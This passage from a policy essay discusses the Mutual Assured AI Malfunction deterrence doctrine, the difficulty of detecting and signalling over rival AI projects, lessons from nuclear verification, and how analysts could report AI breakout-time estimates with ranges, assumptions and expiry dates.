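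Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter rivals from aggressive bids for unilateral dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage such projects before they finish. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because data centres are easy to attack.

A state would escalate in steps, first spying on a rival's AI developers. It could then secretly degrade training runs or make chips fail more often. After that, it could openly launch cyber attacks on data centres or their power plants, then physically attack the same targets, and finally threaten things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They doubt that a state could protect itself by building its data centres underground, because this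 would take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage the site during construction.

In the margin sum, sabotage is a fast countermeasure. If it cut the countermeasure time against the cyber attack from 3.5 months to two weeks, the middle margin would rise from minus three months to zero. But in that example the rival already has the model and could have copied the weights to other sites, and a model that breaks into a hardened network for $168 doesn't need a large data centre. Sabotage works much better during training, so the government has to detect the dash earlier.

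A dangerous AI project may be harder to detect than Hendrycks and colleagues assumed in 2025. They expected such a project to need the world's largest supercomputers, which rivals could find and target. Kaplan later disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which suggests that some dangerous projects could be much smaller. A saboteur would then have to find the right cluster among many that look alike.

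It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. An "aggressive bid" could mean a government project to build superintelligence, a company automating its own research or an unusually large purchase of chips. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining escalation thresholds and signalling intent among the "wicked" problems of AI deterrence, which have no clean technical solution. David Abecassis of MIRI argued in a 2025 critique that the doctrine needs clearer and earlier red lines for the threat to deter anyone. If the line comes too late, the project may finish before rivals act, and if it is vague, a state may cross it without meaning to.

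Covert sabotage may also fail to deter because its target can mistake it for an ordinary bug. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which gives saboteurs cover. But a developer who makes this mistake learns nothing about its rival's resolve and will probably try again. A developer could also suspect sabotage when it has an ordinary bug, and retaliate. For the threat to work, both sides would have to know in advance what each would attack and why, which is the part of the doctrine its proponents find hardest to specify.

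To reduce the danger, they suggest that states could put large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. States could also distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary consumer services, and use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. AI systems could check code and commands on site and report only whether a facility was building a prohibited model. Such inspections would shorten the detection lag and might persuade a rival that it has no reason to attack.

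### Why a long margin can calm a rivalry

A government that believes it has time to respond has less reason to strike first. Pruet and colleagues make this point about AI. Thielmann makes a similar one about nuclear arms control, arguing that verification lowers the worst-case estimates of military planners on both sides, which can reduce spending and ease tension in a crisis. Without verification, each side tends to raise its estimate of the other's forces.

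American estimates of Soviet power show how a warning can be wrong. In 1976 President Ford invited outside experts, known as Team B, to challenge the CIA's assessment of the Soviet military. Nitze, a member, warned that year of an "impending strategic imbalance" while the United States was widening its lead in the number and accuracy of its warheads. Thielmann reports that the CIA's estimates of Soviet missile accuracy and the Backfire bomber's range later proved far more accurate than Team B's.

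In the 1980s the Reagan administration described a suspected Soviet laser weapon at Sary Shagan, a test site in Kazakhstan. American scientists visited in 1989 and concluded that the administration had vastly exaggerated Soviet laser capabilities. The visit gave Washington good reason to believe it had more time, although what the Soviet Union could build hadn't changed. An inspection that ruled out a feared AI project would lengthen the believed breakout time in the same way.

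States can also believe they have more warning time than they do. The Soviet Union violated the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention on a large scale soon after signing it, and the treaty had no verification provisions. Pruet and colleagues worry that uncertainty about AI may already have produced a period of false stability, in which governments put off costly preparations because experts disagree. They also warn that knowing more about a rival can encourage a state to attack if it learns that it would win.

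The calming effect therefore depends on whether the margin is real and rivals can check it. Governments can lengthen the margin by hardening command networks, protecting submarines and agreeing in advance how they will respond. These steps are useful even if the rival never dashes, and they threaten the rival less than preparing for sabotage does.

### Reporting an estimate

Officials should never report breakout time as a single figure. In June 2025, American estimates of how close Iran was to a bomb ranged from a week to three years, largely because officials were measuring to different end points. An AI estimate would be easier to misread because there is no agreed end point.

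| What to report | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Start | "If the rival decides to act" | From the day it has a model that can break into hardened networks unaided |
| End | "Cyber superiority" | When it can disable a named military network for 24 hours |
| Assumptions | None | It has a skilled cyber unit and some knowledge of the network |
| Range | "Nine months" | 3–18 months |
| Basis | "Analysts assess" | Guessed; nobody has timed this preparation |
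| Last check | None | The date when someone last verified the rival's models, chips and cyber units |

The analyst should label every input by how it was obtained. Gan, for example, separates the figures he took from a scenario, assumed, fitted to other numbers or derived from the model. Readers can then see that a precise result, such as an agreement that holds until month 18.9, rests on values that nobody has measured.

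The report should list theft as a separate case with its own probability. It should also distinguish the rival's capacity from evidence that it has decided to act, as American intelligence agencies did with Iran before the 2025 strikes.

An estimate meant to guide a decision should include the margin and name the countermeasure. For the cyber attack, the report could state that isolating the vulnerable parts of the network would leave a margin of between minus 21 and 15 months, that this response has about a 69 per cent chance of coming too late, and that the lags are assumptions. It should also give the result for a response prepared in advance, because a minister who sees only the first result may think that attacking the rival is the only way to gain time.

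The estimate should also carry an expiry date no more than three months away. A new model, a theft or a large shift of chips from serving customers to research should prompt an earlier revision.
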